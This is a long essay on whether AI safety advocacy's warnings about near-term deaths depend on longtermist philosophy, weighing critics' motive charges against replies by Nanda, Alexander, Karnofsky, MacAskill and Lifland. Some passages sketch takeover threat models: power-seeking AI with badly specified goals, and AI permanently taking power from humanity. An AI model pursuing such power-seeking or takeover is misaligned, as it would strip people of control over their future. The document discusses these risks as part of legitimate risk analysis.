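Some leading advocates have explicitly rejected violent replacement. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* reports that when Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, said that consciousness "can go on without meat humans", Bengio responded that efforts to bring this about should be criminalised. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares quote Sutton asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all. The page, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, contrasts this with the more common attitude of people who don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends.

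Peaceful replacement is harder for the advocates to dismiss. Torres quotes Toby Ord's warning that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy", and Bostrom's suggestion that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. Someone who wants our species to continue largely unchanged could give money to reduce "existential risk" and then find that Bostrom's use of the term includes the outcome she wants.

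Ord and Bostrom say that humanity should be able to change, and a person can want that without wanting anybody to die or to change against their will. Torres accepts that posthumans might live alongside "legacy humans", though perhaps in the way we live with sheep or dogs.

Torres's own ethics also complicates the complaint. In the 2025 paper, Torres identifies as an equivalence theorist, "with some qualifications". On an equivalence view, nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose not to have children and the species died out. If humans died out just as voluntarily while machines took over, it is hard to see why the extinction would be the bad part. Torres would personally like our species to "stick around", but that preference doesn't show that advocates are making a moral mistake.

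A better objection in the Truthdig article is that a small and privileged group designed this future and wants to impose it on everyone else. People who agree that AI shouldn't kill them haven't agreed to digital successors. An advocate who treated the first agreement as including the second would be making the move Shackel described, with "don't let AI kill everyone" as the motte and a posthuman future as the bailey. Torres shows that the two positions often occur together, but agreeing with the Center for AI Safety's sentence doesn't require accepting the posthuman one.

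### Survivors and the stars

Some of the best evidence of what advocates value is in their public statements. Truthdig reports that someone on Twitter asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive to form a viable reproductive population, "with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. In that case, he said, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

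This supports the critics' claim about motive. The magazine Arc gives Yudkowsky's odds of doom as 99.5%. If AI would otherwise kill all eight billion of us with that probability, the expected toll is 7.96 billion. Someone who counted only the living, and who had a sure way to prevent the disaster, could accept any number of deaths below that, so they would insist on at least 40 million survivors. Yudkowsky's limit depends instead on whether humanity could recover. Torres cites estimates of the minimum viable population that run from 150 to 40,000. Even if "room to spare" means many times those figures, Yudkowsky might accept far fewer than 40 million survivors.

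At his odds, concern for living people would already justify accepting an appalling number of deaths. His stated limit goes further, and his reason is the chance of reaching the stars. However, this was a short reply to a provocative question, and he may have meant that nothing could justify going past that limit, without meaning that everything short of it would be fine.

Altman also predicted, in a 2016 interview with *The New Yorker* quoted in Torres's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026), that those who come after us would either "conquer the galaxy" or end consciousness in the universe for good. He called a merger between people and machines "our best scenario". Two years later he signed up with a company that planned to preserve his brain so that it could be digitised. His prediction is about the far future, but his decision to sign up looks more like a wish to avoid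 his own death.

Both men made these remarks in public. Altman made his to a famous magazine seven years before he signed the 2023 statement, and Yudkowsky posted his on Twitter. Many readers of the statement may never have seen these remarks or the forum posts Gleiberman collected, but the remarks count against the idea that advocates planned to conceal their hopes.

### Who belongs in the bundle

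Torres's argument depends on being able to say who "they" are. The name Torres uses is TESCREAL, which, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, Torres coined with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It stands for:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism and cosmism, near-synonyms for the hope of settling space and creating new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon
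- rationalism, the community Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Torres says that many notable signatories of the statement are TESCREALists and that at least 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding comes from that community. Torres doesn't say that every signatory is a TESCREAList.

The best-known reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk* by Ozy Brennan, who had told AI safety donors to stop hiding behind poverty examples. Brennan thinks the label is useful for describing assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in voting, which a medieval peasant might notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both expect AI to transform the future and think minds descended from ours should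 spread through space.

Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a conversation from the assumptions behind it. It is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

Torres's definition of a TESCREAList is a serious problem for the argument about extinction, because it includes anyone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies. An effective altruist who also belongs to the rationalist community would qualify even if she had no opinion about digital successors, but the argument works only if she welcomes them. The figure for the Center's funding has the same weakness, because we can't infer from it how many of the funders would be content to see *Homo sapiens* replaced. Signatures are even weaker evidence of people's reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), ended his discussion of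 the statement by writing that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

Brennan then argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". In Brennan's view, people who think AI might drive us extinct within 30 years worry most about AI, while people who doubt it put climate change higher.

That seems too strong, given Brennan's own example. Ord estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change causes human extinction. Brennan says a non-longtermist should respond by prioritising climate change a bit more, whereas a longtermist should "seriously consider temporarily banning airplanes". Both are responding to the same probability of the same disaster, so they differ because of their philosophy.

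## The advocates' reply: fear of AI catastrophe does not need longtermism

Many AI safety advocates think the chance of AI causing human extinction is at least ten times Ord's estimate for climate change, and that at those odds a person's philosophy hardly matters. This view underlies the separability claim, that someone can have sufficient reason to try to prevent an AI catastrophe without being a longtermist.

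The argument is short:

1. There is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within the next few decades.
2. People can lower that chance by working on it.
3. On nearly every moral view, a substantial chance that most people will die calls for a serious effort to lower it, if anyone can.

It follows that people should make a serious effort. None of the premises mentions anyone who hasn't been born.

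The controversial premises are the first two, which are about AI. Only the third is about morality, and it is weak enough for people with very different moral views to accept. For a utilitarian who counts only the living, a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who cares more about rights may object to companies risking other people's lives without asking them, and a parent may just not want her children to die.

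The researcher Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). He thought the risk of a disaster killing billions of people now alive was alarmingly high, and that people could reduce it at a reasonable cost. One of his examples was the American programme to track asteroids and comets, which began long before the word "longtermism" existed.

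### Two reasons, each of them enough

An advocate who also cares about the far future can be sincere when she cites risks to living people, because someone can have two reasons for a decision, each sufficient on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose a woman at a dinner refuses a glass of wine both because she is pregnant and because she is driving home. If she tells her host only that she is driving, she withholds one reason, but the reason she gives is real, because she would have refused for that reason alone.

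If the woman in the example used to drink before driving, she gave the host an excuse. We can test advocates in a similar way by asking whether they would still work on AI if they decided that distant generations didn't matter.

Neel Nanda passes this test because he already doubts the philosophy. In 2022 he was working full-time on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in a forum post that he was very sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, including by adding happy people. He had some sympathy for person-affecting views and didn't really consider himself a longtermist. He gave living people somewhat more weight than people in the near future and much more than people in the distant future. He thought none of this made any important difference to what he should do.

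Nanda argued that two claims were enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommend in practice: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and engineered disease has at least a 0.1% chance. His own guess for AI was 10–20%. He supported the claim about AI by comparing us to gorillas, which survive mainly because a more intelligent species allows them to. We may build machines that are more intelligent than us, we don't know how to specify their goals reliably, and a machine that can plan and understands power may find that seeking power helps it reach its goals. For the claim about disease, he asked readers to imagine Covid with the 30% death rate of smallpox.

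Nanda complained that introductions to effective altruism, mostly written by longtermists, focused on moral philosophy. He thought newcomers would accept only so many strange ideas, and that if they accepted just one, it should be that AI might kill them. One commenter replied that Nanda had needed more than a page to make the case for AI risk, whereas the case for longtermism takes a few sentences.

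Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* came soon afterwards, and he apologised to Nanda for accidentally plagiarising him when a reader pointed out the resemblance. He explained why the two philosophies usually lead to the same work. Most longtermists he knew of expected AI to end or transform civilisation within about a century, so they concentrated on the same century as a thoughtful person who ignored everything after it. The typical pandemic project longtermists funded was meant to prevent outbreaks in the next 10 to 30 years, when most people now alive would be among the victims.

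He had practical reasons for leaving the far future out of conversations with non-philosophers. People would then argue about whether they were likely to die soon, which he thought was the important question, rather than about the year 30,000. He also admitted that this would head off accusations of neglecting people who are suffering now. But he said philosophers "shouldn't be constrained by PR considerations", and that if longtermism is what motivates them, "they should say so".

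The proviso makes it hard to read the post as advice to longtermists to hide their motives. But the proviso doesn't cover campaigners and funders who share those motives and aren't philosophers. MacAskill, the philosopher it most obviously applied to, replied that he was inclined to promote longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

Holden Karnofsky's views carry extra weight because he co-founded Open Philanthropy. *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* is a dialogue between a utilitarian version of himself and a non-utilitarian one. The utilitarian usually wins, but the other feels he has been "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative". Karnofsky says that if he had $1 billion to spend, these arguments about future people would move him to put a chunk of it into reducing existential risk, but probably less than half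 if they were the only arguments for doing so.

But he doesn't think they are the only arguments. He writes that he cares about AI mostly because the risk is very large and very neglected. He thinks such risks would be worth focusing on even with "much more modest estimates" of how many people they might affect. This is evidence against the motive claim in his case, since he had considered how much the far-future argument mattered to him and found another more compelling.

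It is less clear how modest the estimates could be. Karnofsky begins the essay with several ways to count the lives that preventing extinction might save, starting with the eight billion people now alive and the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations. Someone who uses the second number is not a strong longtermist, but is still counting many people who don't exist yet. Some years after his post, Nanda made the related point that he thought most people would care about extinction partly for the sake of their future children and grandchildren, and of what they leave behind, without accepting any grand theory. So people can reject longtermism without counting only the living, and the separability claim is easier to defend if it allows this middle position. The warning that AI may kill you and everyone you know, however, refers only to people now alive.

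### The chance of dying young

In July 2022, a forum user posted *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* under the name AISafetyIsNotLongtermist. The user tried to show how large the danger to living people would be if the movement's own forecasts were right.

The author, a 23-year-old man in the UK, estimated his own chance of dying from AI over the next 30 years. He started with Cotra's forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at a little under 50%. He then multiplied this by 7.9%, a figure he took from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The result was a 3.7% chance of dying from AI, compared with a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else, based on official UK life tables. If he died within 30 years, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 out of 9, or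 41%. No other single cause accounted for more than a quarter of the remaining deaths, so AI came out as the most likely cause.

The author admitted that looking only at early deaths had inflated the 41% figure. Over a long enough period, AI's share of deaths would fall to at most 7.9%, because everyone eventually dies of something. He also warned that almost everyone who had studied these probabilities was already inclined to worry about them. A critic in the comments objected to combining well-established death rates with a guess about something unprecedented. If the 3.7% is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the 41% could be anywhere from about 6% to 87%.

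Another commenter found what may be a more serious problem. Carlsmith's 7.9% was for existential catastrophe, which includes cases in which AI takes power permanently but people survive. The post is about personal survival, yet its calculation treats all of these cases as deaths.

The author's motives are also more complicated than the username suggests. In a later comment, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist said that he worked on AI safety "for consequentialist reasons" and that the work seemed "overwhelmingly sensible" from a longtermist perspective. He wanted to show that it also made sense from other perspectives, including some he found more motivating, but added that it would be worth doing even if those perspectives didn't support it.

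The author disclosed his other reasons and thinks the title's reason is a good one, even if a critic could say that giving a reason he could do without is exactly the behaviour they object to. He hoped the thought of dying young would make people feel the force of an argument they might otherwise treat as an abstract puzzle. He didn't claim to be acting out of self-interest, because one researcher can do very little to change his own chance of survival.

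### A low bar for large disasters

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) uses a principle from ordinary risk management to explain why people should worry about even a 1% chance of an AI disaster. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Most people would accept a 1% chance of their umbrella getting wet because little harm would follow. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thinks the principle needs a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

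His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather. They argued for hours to delay the launch, but NASA officials were "appalled", and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it was aiming for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

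Price thinks we should demand that a technology that threatens eight billion people be far safer than commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Nanda's 1% is 100,000 times higher.

He then applies the principle to the burden of proof. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms do roughly the opposite with chest pain, treating many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid missing a real one. Wrongly dismissing the danger of AI could be the worst mistake anyone ever makes, so Price thinks people who dismiss it have much more to prove than people who take it seriously.

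One objection is that the principle would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts that it needs some limit, and suggests relying on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. But he says the problem doesn't arise for AI at present, because the probabilities that its critics cite are far from tiny. His reply depends on how far we trust those probabilities, and he concedes that leading experts disagree.

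Price's account of *Challenger* also bears on the motive claim. He says decision-makers often have to listen to safety warnings amid attacks on the character and motives of the people giving them, and should ignore the attacks unless they affect the credibility of the warnings. This is good advice, and most of the evidence about what effective altruists privately care about doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. But motives can affect credibility, because someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake may be tempted to overstate the danger to get people to act. Listeners therefore have a reason to check her estimate against those of people without that belief.

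The *Challenger* comparison shows why a 1% risk deserves attention, but not how much we should spend to reduce it or what to do when several possible disasters are at least that likely.

### Refuting a premise the argument doesn't use

Advocates complain that critics refute longtermism and then act as if they had also refuted the risk from AI. Suppose a philosopher proves that we have no duty to bring trillions of happy people into existence. She has defeated one argument for preventing an AI catastrophe, but AI is still as likely to kill us. To defeat the argument for protecting people alive today, she would have to show that the danger is negligible or that we can't reduce it.

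The complaint is justified against Gleiberman, who treated AI safety, existential risk and longtermism as one item, and against people who use "long-term" to mean "existential". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, who used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with "immediate" risks. This wording presupposes that the disaster is far away, which is one of the points in dispute.

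Swoboda and colleagues also examine the popular objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They find no evidence for some critics' claim that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the objection were right, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but the danger might still be real.

But the advocates helped create this confusion. Alexander wrote that many of the movement's discussions of AI began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as we do. Critics who attack that argument are responding to one that advocates used. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist was complaining about fellow effective altruists when he said that talk of longtermism obscures the danger to people alive today. Even Price, who defends taking the danger seriously now, refers to "catastrophic long-term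 risks of AI".

A commenter under Alexander's post said that many university students and organisers they had talked to had serious reservations about longtermism as a philosophy, but not about it as a practical project, because in practice it usually meant not dying in the next 100 years. The commenter was frustrated that introductory courses took "such a strange path to something so intuitive".

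### Serious effort and first place

The conclusion of the separability argument is that AI deserves a serious effort, but so do many other problems, including malaria and nuclear war. Someone with one career or one donation to give needs to know which problem she can do most about, and she can't work that out from a 1% chance of extinction.

Nanda's post moves between these two conclusions. In his summary, he says the two probabilities are enough to justify the movement's main practical recommendations, namely working on AI or engineered disease. But he also concedes that someone could accept his arguments and reasonably think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is an even bigger problem. One commenter objected that this caveat reversed the post's conclusion. Another pointed out that a problem's importance isn't enough without a good plan for solving it, and that some experts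 think careless safety work could make things worse. Nanda granted the point about plans, then defended the weaker claim that most disagreements about priorities come from disagreements about facts and that moral philosophy is secondary.

Alexander similarly begins with what would persuade people to care about AI, and then argues that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do. This second claim requires a comparison with other uses of the money, which he sketches with a $30 million example. A commenter found the agreement suspicious, because counting all future generations ought to change a person's values enormously, and it would be surprising if her priorities stayed the same.

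The agreement isn't complete even for work on catastrophes. To someone who counts only deaths, going from 99% of people killed to 100% is no worse than going from 80% to 81%. A longtermist, who also cares about the descendants of any survivors, has a much stronger reason to pay for refuges that might keep a few people alive. Another commenter added that longtermists want to lower the risk permanently, while a person concerned only with the living may be satisfied if it stays low for her lifetime.

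The probability also matters much more without longtermism. Karnofsky's utilitarian imagines choosing between saving 10,000 people today and reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. He expects about 10 million billion future people, so the reduction is worth 100 million lives and he should choose it. If he counted only the eight billion people alive now, it would be worth 80 lives and he should save the 10,000. This is why Karnofsky is confident about working on large risks but less sure about very small ones.

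A teacher of introductory courses in effective altruism, commenting on Alexander's post, made the same point using annual averages. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next century is equivalent to about seven million deaths a year, roughly 17 times the number from malaria. At 1%, the number is comparable to malaria's. At 0.1%, or 70,000 deaths a year, the teacher still considered AI a real problem but thought it deserved fewer resources than more likely ones. A longtermist could put AI first even at 0.1%.

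Some people who make the separability claim accept this limit. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist asked himself whether AI safety would obviously be the top priority for someone with a person-affecting view, and answered "probably not". He expected it to come first if the long-term future was worth even two to ten times as much as the present, which is far less than most longtermists think. A commenter on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) argued similarly that someone who cares only about the near term could easily prefer to fund malaria nets, but that common-sense concern for future generations, without strong longtermism, is enough to support much more work on catastrophes.

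In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports government action against catastrophes, so the case doesn't depend on longtermism. They also warn that one prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because no democratic government could use it to set policy. It would require governments to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices for people now alive.

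If Shulman and Thornley are right, the two arguments support the same policies only up to a point, beyond which concern for the far future might justify sacrifices that concern for living people does not.

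## The view that advocates should state their far-future reasons

Once the two arguments diverge, someone who joined the cause because AI might kill her may not follow people who joined for the sake of future generations. William MacAskill worried about this in an August 2022 comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He wrote that Alexander's question kept him up at night, but that he disagreed with Alexander's answer.

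MacAskill answered "maybe" when asked whether longtermists and everyone else agree about what to do, and added that he personally didn't think so. Even if they did, he thought the agreement was fragile and could end as more money reached the field or the evidence changed. He was nervous about any plan that wasn't about promoting "what we fundamentally believe or care about".

He made an exception for weaker versions of a fundamental belief if they were "on track" to the full belief, which is how he justified promoting longtermism and not strong longtermism. He was more confident in the weaker claim, and he thought it captured almost all the value because the strong view usually recommends the same actions at present. This is awkward because he wouldn't accept the same kind of temporary agreement from Alexander. His best answer is that people who hold the weaker view would still try to protect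 the future if circumstances changed, whereas people who only want to survive might not.

### Goals and means

MacAskill wanted advocates to promote goals rather than means. A means serves a goal only in certain circumstances, and people who have learned to want the means may keep wanting it after those circumstances change.

He took his examples from other campaigns. If you tell people to eat less meat for their health, they may eat less beef and more chicken. That could be fine for their hearts, but a chicken provides far fewer meals than a cow, so a campaigner who cares about animals may cause more of them to suffer. His other example was the 1970s campaign against nuclear power, which he blames for environmentalists' lasting hatred of "one of the best bits of clean tech we have".

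The meat campaigner resembles the advocate in the motte-and-bailey charge because she gives a true reason that isn't her own. The opponents of nuclear power, however, may have been completely open about their reasons. MacAskill's objection applies to both, so it is mostly about losing control of a movement's direction and only partly about honesty.

Longtermists see preventing an AI disaster in the next few decades as a means to a good long-run future, while for Neel Nanda, who doubts longtermism, it is much closer to the goal itself. MacAskill accepted that his advice would lead people to different messages. He also wanted people to promote the ideas they were least likely to abandon within ten years. For him that was longtermism, but he suspected many others were more confident that transformative AI was a huge deal and that too few people were thinking about it.

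Another commenter on the post explained why the near danger might be the weaker of the two ideas. He thought arguments for a high chance of disaster were usually "brittle", and that someone could easily construct equally brittle arguments for a low one. His own estimate came from years of working on the subject, so he could offer others little more than his word. In his view, longtermism makes the exact figure matter less. But a listener who doubts the estimate may also doubt that future generations matter so much.

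### Three ways the short pitch could go wrong

MacAskill gave three examples of what might happen if advocates promoted only the danger to people now alive.

The first was that their recruits would miss other ways to improve the long-run future. Suppose researchers learn to make AI do what its owners want, and the owners use it to impose bad values permanently. MacAskill thought a large part of the future's expected value would be lost this way. This could happen without anyone dying, so people would not learn of the risk from being told "AI might kill you."

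Four years later, longtermists themselves were paying more attention to such outcomes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed a shift towards risks like an extreme concentration of power. MacAskill replied to her that AI safety "is about who we want to guide the future", not about whether there will be one. He thought that if AI took power from humanity, the chance of our species surviving past 2100 was above 50% and maybe 80% or more, because keeping some humans alive would require so little of a superintelligent AI that even a slight reason to do it might be enough. Another participant found the arguments that humans would go extinct in that situation quite compelling.

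Someone with MacAskill's view could truthfully say that AI might kill everyone, but that would be a poor summary of what worries them. They wouldn't necessarily need to cite the far future to explain their actual worry, since people alive now would also suffer under a dictator with a superintelligent AI. Hutchinson notes that many people find this danger more plausible than extinction.

A forum discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, gives a better example of what the short pitch leaves out. MacAskill agreed that preventing extinction has wider support than other ways of improving the future. He said that hardly anyone is interested in ensuring that resources outside our solar system go to their best use, and that what people want will sometimes be "actively opposed to what is in fact best" if the best outcome requires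 sacrifices from those alive today.

MacAskill's second fear was that advocates would lead some people to favor faster AI development. People who don't care about distant generations might hear how important AI is, notice that it could give them "a digital immortality of bliss", and decide that the risk was small in comparison. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence shows that someone can reason this way even if the risk is large. But nobody in these discussions identified a person who had come to favor acceleration because of the warnings, and MacAskill himself said the view was already common in Silicon Valley.

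In his third example, AI progress slows considerably over the next ten years, and the near-term danger no longer looks so high. People who joined because of that danger then "just do whatever instead", and those who recruited them get a bad reputation. MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI had advanced much faster than most people anticipated. Because there has been no such slowdown so far, we don't know whether the recruits would have left.

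### Lifland's objection

Eli Lifland complained more directly about honesty. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, he tested whether the present-people case was enough. Like one of Alexander's commenters, he suspected that the two arguments led too neatly to the same conclusion. His rough estimates, counting only living people, put AI too close to other causes for him to be confident that it ranked first.

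In the comments, Lifland told Alexander that it was very unclear whether short-term reasoning usually led to the longtermists' conclusions, so making the short-term pitch felt "intellectually dishonest to some extent". Even if every sentence of the pitch is true, listeners can infer that the short-term reasons are enough to support those conclusions, and Lifland thought advocates didn't know whether they were.

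Alexander doubted that the calculations had much to do with how anyone decides. If you asked a normal person whether to stop everyone she loves from dying or to give chickens bigger cages, her answer wouldn't depend on a cost-effectiveness estimate. A perfect philosopher would have a dozen other "annoying questions" to settle, such as whether to count the end of all animal suffering as a benefit of extinction.

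He then said that his own longtermism, "such as it is", came down to a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland pointed out that the original post had left this out, and said the pitch would feel less dishonest if advocates were clear that this feeling was a substantial part of why they cared.

This is a minor example of what critics allege, because Alexander had recommended a way of talking to non-philosophers that omitted one of his own reasons. But he volunteered that reason on the same public forum within a few months. It is also a modest reason, since many people who have never heard of longtermism would agree that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths.

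Lifland's proposed wording would have made the reason explicit:

- Introduce the risks before using the word "longtermism", which makes people think of schemes to influence events centuries from now.
- Say that many of the risks are fairly near, but that advocates give them such high priority partly because humanity could have a long future if it avoids them.
- Compare this with things people already care about for the sake of future generations, such as climate change.

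One person who replied similarly suggested that advocates open with the possibility of a catastrophe soon, which the person considered the most important message and more likely to go down well. Advocates could mention future generations "a few steps after" as an additional reason.

This would work in a book or a course, where most of the audience gets past the opening. But a television viewer may never hear the later steps, and a one-sentence statement has no room for them, so even an advocate who follows the advice sincerely will leave large audiences with only the first reason.

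Lifland's standard also varied with the audience. Intellectual honesty felt "very important" to him when recruiting people to work on the risks, because he wanted them to have coherent reasons. He was less sure about donors, and "even less sure about policymakers". In general he wanted to be as honest as possible "while maintaining similar first-order effectiveness". This ordering makes sense for building a good research community, but it seems backwards if the aim is to avoid misleading people, because a recruit will spend years among people who discuss the far future, whereas a policymaker may hear one briefing and then make decisions for millions of others.

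He was also suspicious of appeals to self-preservation, arguing that someone who cared only about herself and her family would probably do better to enjoy her remaining time than to spend it on AI research. He conceded that fear for one's family might be a useful motive, but advised caution about relying on "incoherent justifications".

A commenter on Alexander's post said the "most honest" approach was to be upfront about both your philosophy and your estimate of the danger. The commenter didn't expect this to put people off, since anyone who accepted even a moderate version of either would take AI much more seriously.

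### Saying more than "the risk is high"

Another forum post from 2022 argued that advocates should do more than tell people the risk is high. Its author gave the argument about a 50% chance of being right. He worried that if the risk fell, or turned out to be much lower than advocates thought, the people they had persuaded might move on to other problems. He thought this would be bad because, from a longtermist perspective, even a fairly small risk is too high.

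For the recruits, though, leaving would be reasonable, because the large danger that brought them in has gone. The author wanted to give them a second reason to stay, which is fair if he states it when they join. If he waited until the danger had shrunk, they could justly complain that the terms had changed.

He also suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had told people only that effective charities are effective, the movement might have taken much longer to consider existential risk. Finally, he feared that people would dismiss AI advocates as alarmists, as some had dismissed the climate group Extinction Rebellion, but he was least confident about this concern.

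Nanda replied that if you already think the risk from AI is important, longtermism is "bad marketing and unnecessarily exclusionary". He argued that almost anyone can agree that powerful AI should do what we want, and that adding a niche philosophy with some "pretty unsavoury conclusions" drives away potential allies. He said people also easily confuse longtermism with neglecting the living or chasing tiny probabilities. He also found it patronising to present concern for future people as an important moral insight.

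When the author asked how the idea could be both niche and obvious, Nanda admitted that he had run two ideas together. The niche one is that the far future matters so much that it mostly outweighs the present, and the obvious one is that future people matter too. He believed something in between, that the long-term future matters a lot and society invests too little in it. He would be glad if most people accepted this, but he didn't think it changed what to do about AI.

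Nanda doesn't rely on longtermism, so he hides nothing by leaving it out. If advocates have a duty to state their far-future reasons, it applies only to those who have them. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". Someone like Nanda could do that without mentioning the far future.

### Reasons as messages

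The participants started this argument in public, before many of the critics joined it. Lifland published his post on 14 August 2022, almost four weeks before Torres's article about the marketing of longtermism appeared in Salon (2022). Gleiberman's study followed in 2023. The participants' posts, like the documents Gleiberman collected, are evidence against a secret plan, but they did little to inform the wider public.

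Both sides also discussed which message would win more support. MacAskill cited message tests in which "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk", and AI came last among about ten dangers that people wanted the government to prepare for. Someone asked to see the data and pointed out that two of the three most popular messages seemed to emphasise risk more than the long term. MacAskill said it wasn't obvious which idea "plays better PR-wise". He didn't think that talking about the future would lose the movement support, which made his case for doing so easier to make, though perhaps less impressive.

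Advocates who discuss the far future can still be selective about it. A psychology professor in the same discussion wanted advocates to talk about it more in public, because hopeful visions might reach people whom warnings of doom would not. But he also warned that "exotic transhumanist visions" would alienate religious and conservative listeners, and said advocates should make the future sound familiar. That would leave out the digital successors, which Torres most wants the public to hear about.

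One commenter disliked MacAskill's talk of "memes" because it sounded "as if we're trying to trick people into believing in something". The commenter wanted advocates to make arguments for people who wanted to understand an idea's merits. MacAskill's condition that advocates promote only memes they believe rules out lying, but it doesn't answer this complaint, because an advocate can believe everything she says and still care more about persuading people than about giving them what they need to judge it.

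By 2025 MacAskill was attacking what he called effective altruism's "PR mentality", which he thought the movement had acquired after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's major funders. He urged people to argue for what they thought was true and important instead of asking what was good for the brand. Part of his reason was that the movement would be controversial "whatever we do", so candour now had less of a downside.

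## What the main funders wrote and paid for

Funders had less room than forum commenters to be vague about their reasons, because they had to decide how much money each cause would get. According to *EA is more than longtermism*, about 60% of the money that effective altruists gave away in 2021 came from Open Philanthropy. Most of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff explained many of their decisions on its website, so readers can follow what they said about AI from 2016 onwards.

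### The case for AI in 2016

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that AI would be a major priority that year. He judged causes by their importance, how neglected they were, and their tractability, meaning how much useful work money could buy. AI's importance depended on "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years.

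He thought it could lead to a global catastrophe if terrorists or an authoritarian government misused it, or by accident if a very capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He also discussed job losses, but expected them to be less extreme and to come gradually enough for people to respond.

The main text never mentions future generations. It comes closest when it says that misuse could have "long-lasting or even permanent effects" on the world. But Karnofsky didn't tell readers that AI would probably kill them either. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He also worried that publicity about the risks had already led to exaggerated media stories and might lead to premature regulation, which would be an odd concern for someone planning to win over the public with fear.

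Without the 20-year window, he would still have funded work on AI, but he wouldn't have given it so much of his senior staff's time.

A critic could reply that Karnofsky never said whose losses made the stakes so high. He thought the accident was unlikely and that early work on it might be futile, so his argument depends heavily on how many people a catastrophe would harm. He might have been counting people who didn't exist yet. He addressed that question in two later posts.

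### Dividing the money between moral outlooks

Seven months later, *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy funded such different causes. It defined a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as buying malaria nets or campaigning to get hens out of cages. Karnofsky noted that some people expected their giving to mostly affect the long-term future, which might give work on global catastrophes "overwhelming importance". A footnote cited Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

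Karnofsky didn't want to bet everything on one worldview, partly because the best opportunities in a small field soon run out. He guessed that ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose you have $100 million and ten worldviews, and $10 million does one unit of good under each of nine worldviews and five units under the tenth. Dividing the money equally does 14 units of good, while spending it all on the tenth worldview only doubles its five units to ten.

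Some people had questioned Open Philanthropy's motives, and Karnofsky also thought that funding some causes with more obvious appeal would help the press get "an accurate read on our core values", which could make a substantial difference to its "brand and credibility". He gave this as one of several secondary benefits, though someone who shares Gleiberman's suspicions might conclude that the malaria grants were there to make the AI grants look respectable. The health grants would have been an expensive way to do that, and by the organisation's own count, its grants to proven health programmes have saved over 100,000 lives.

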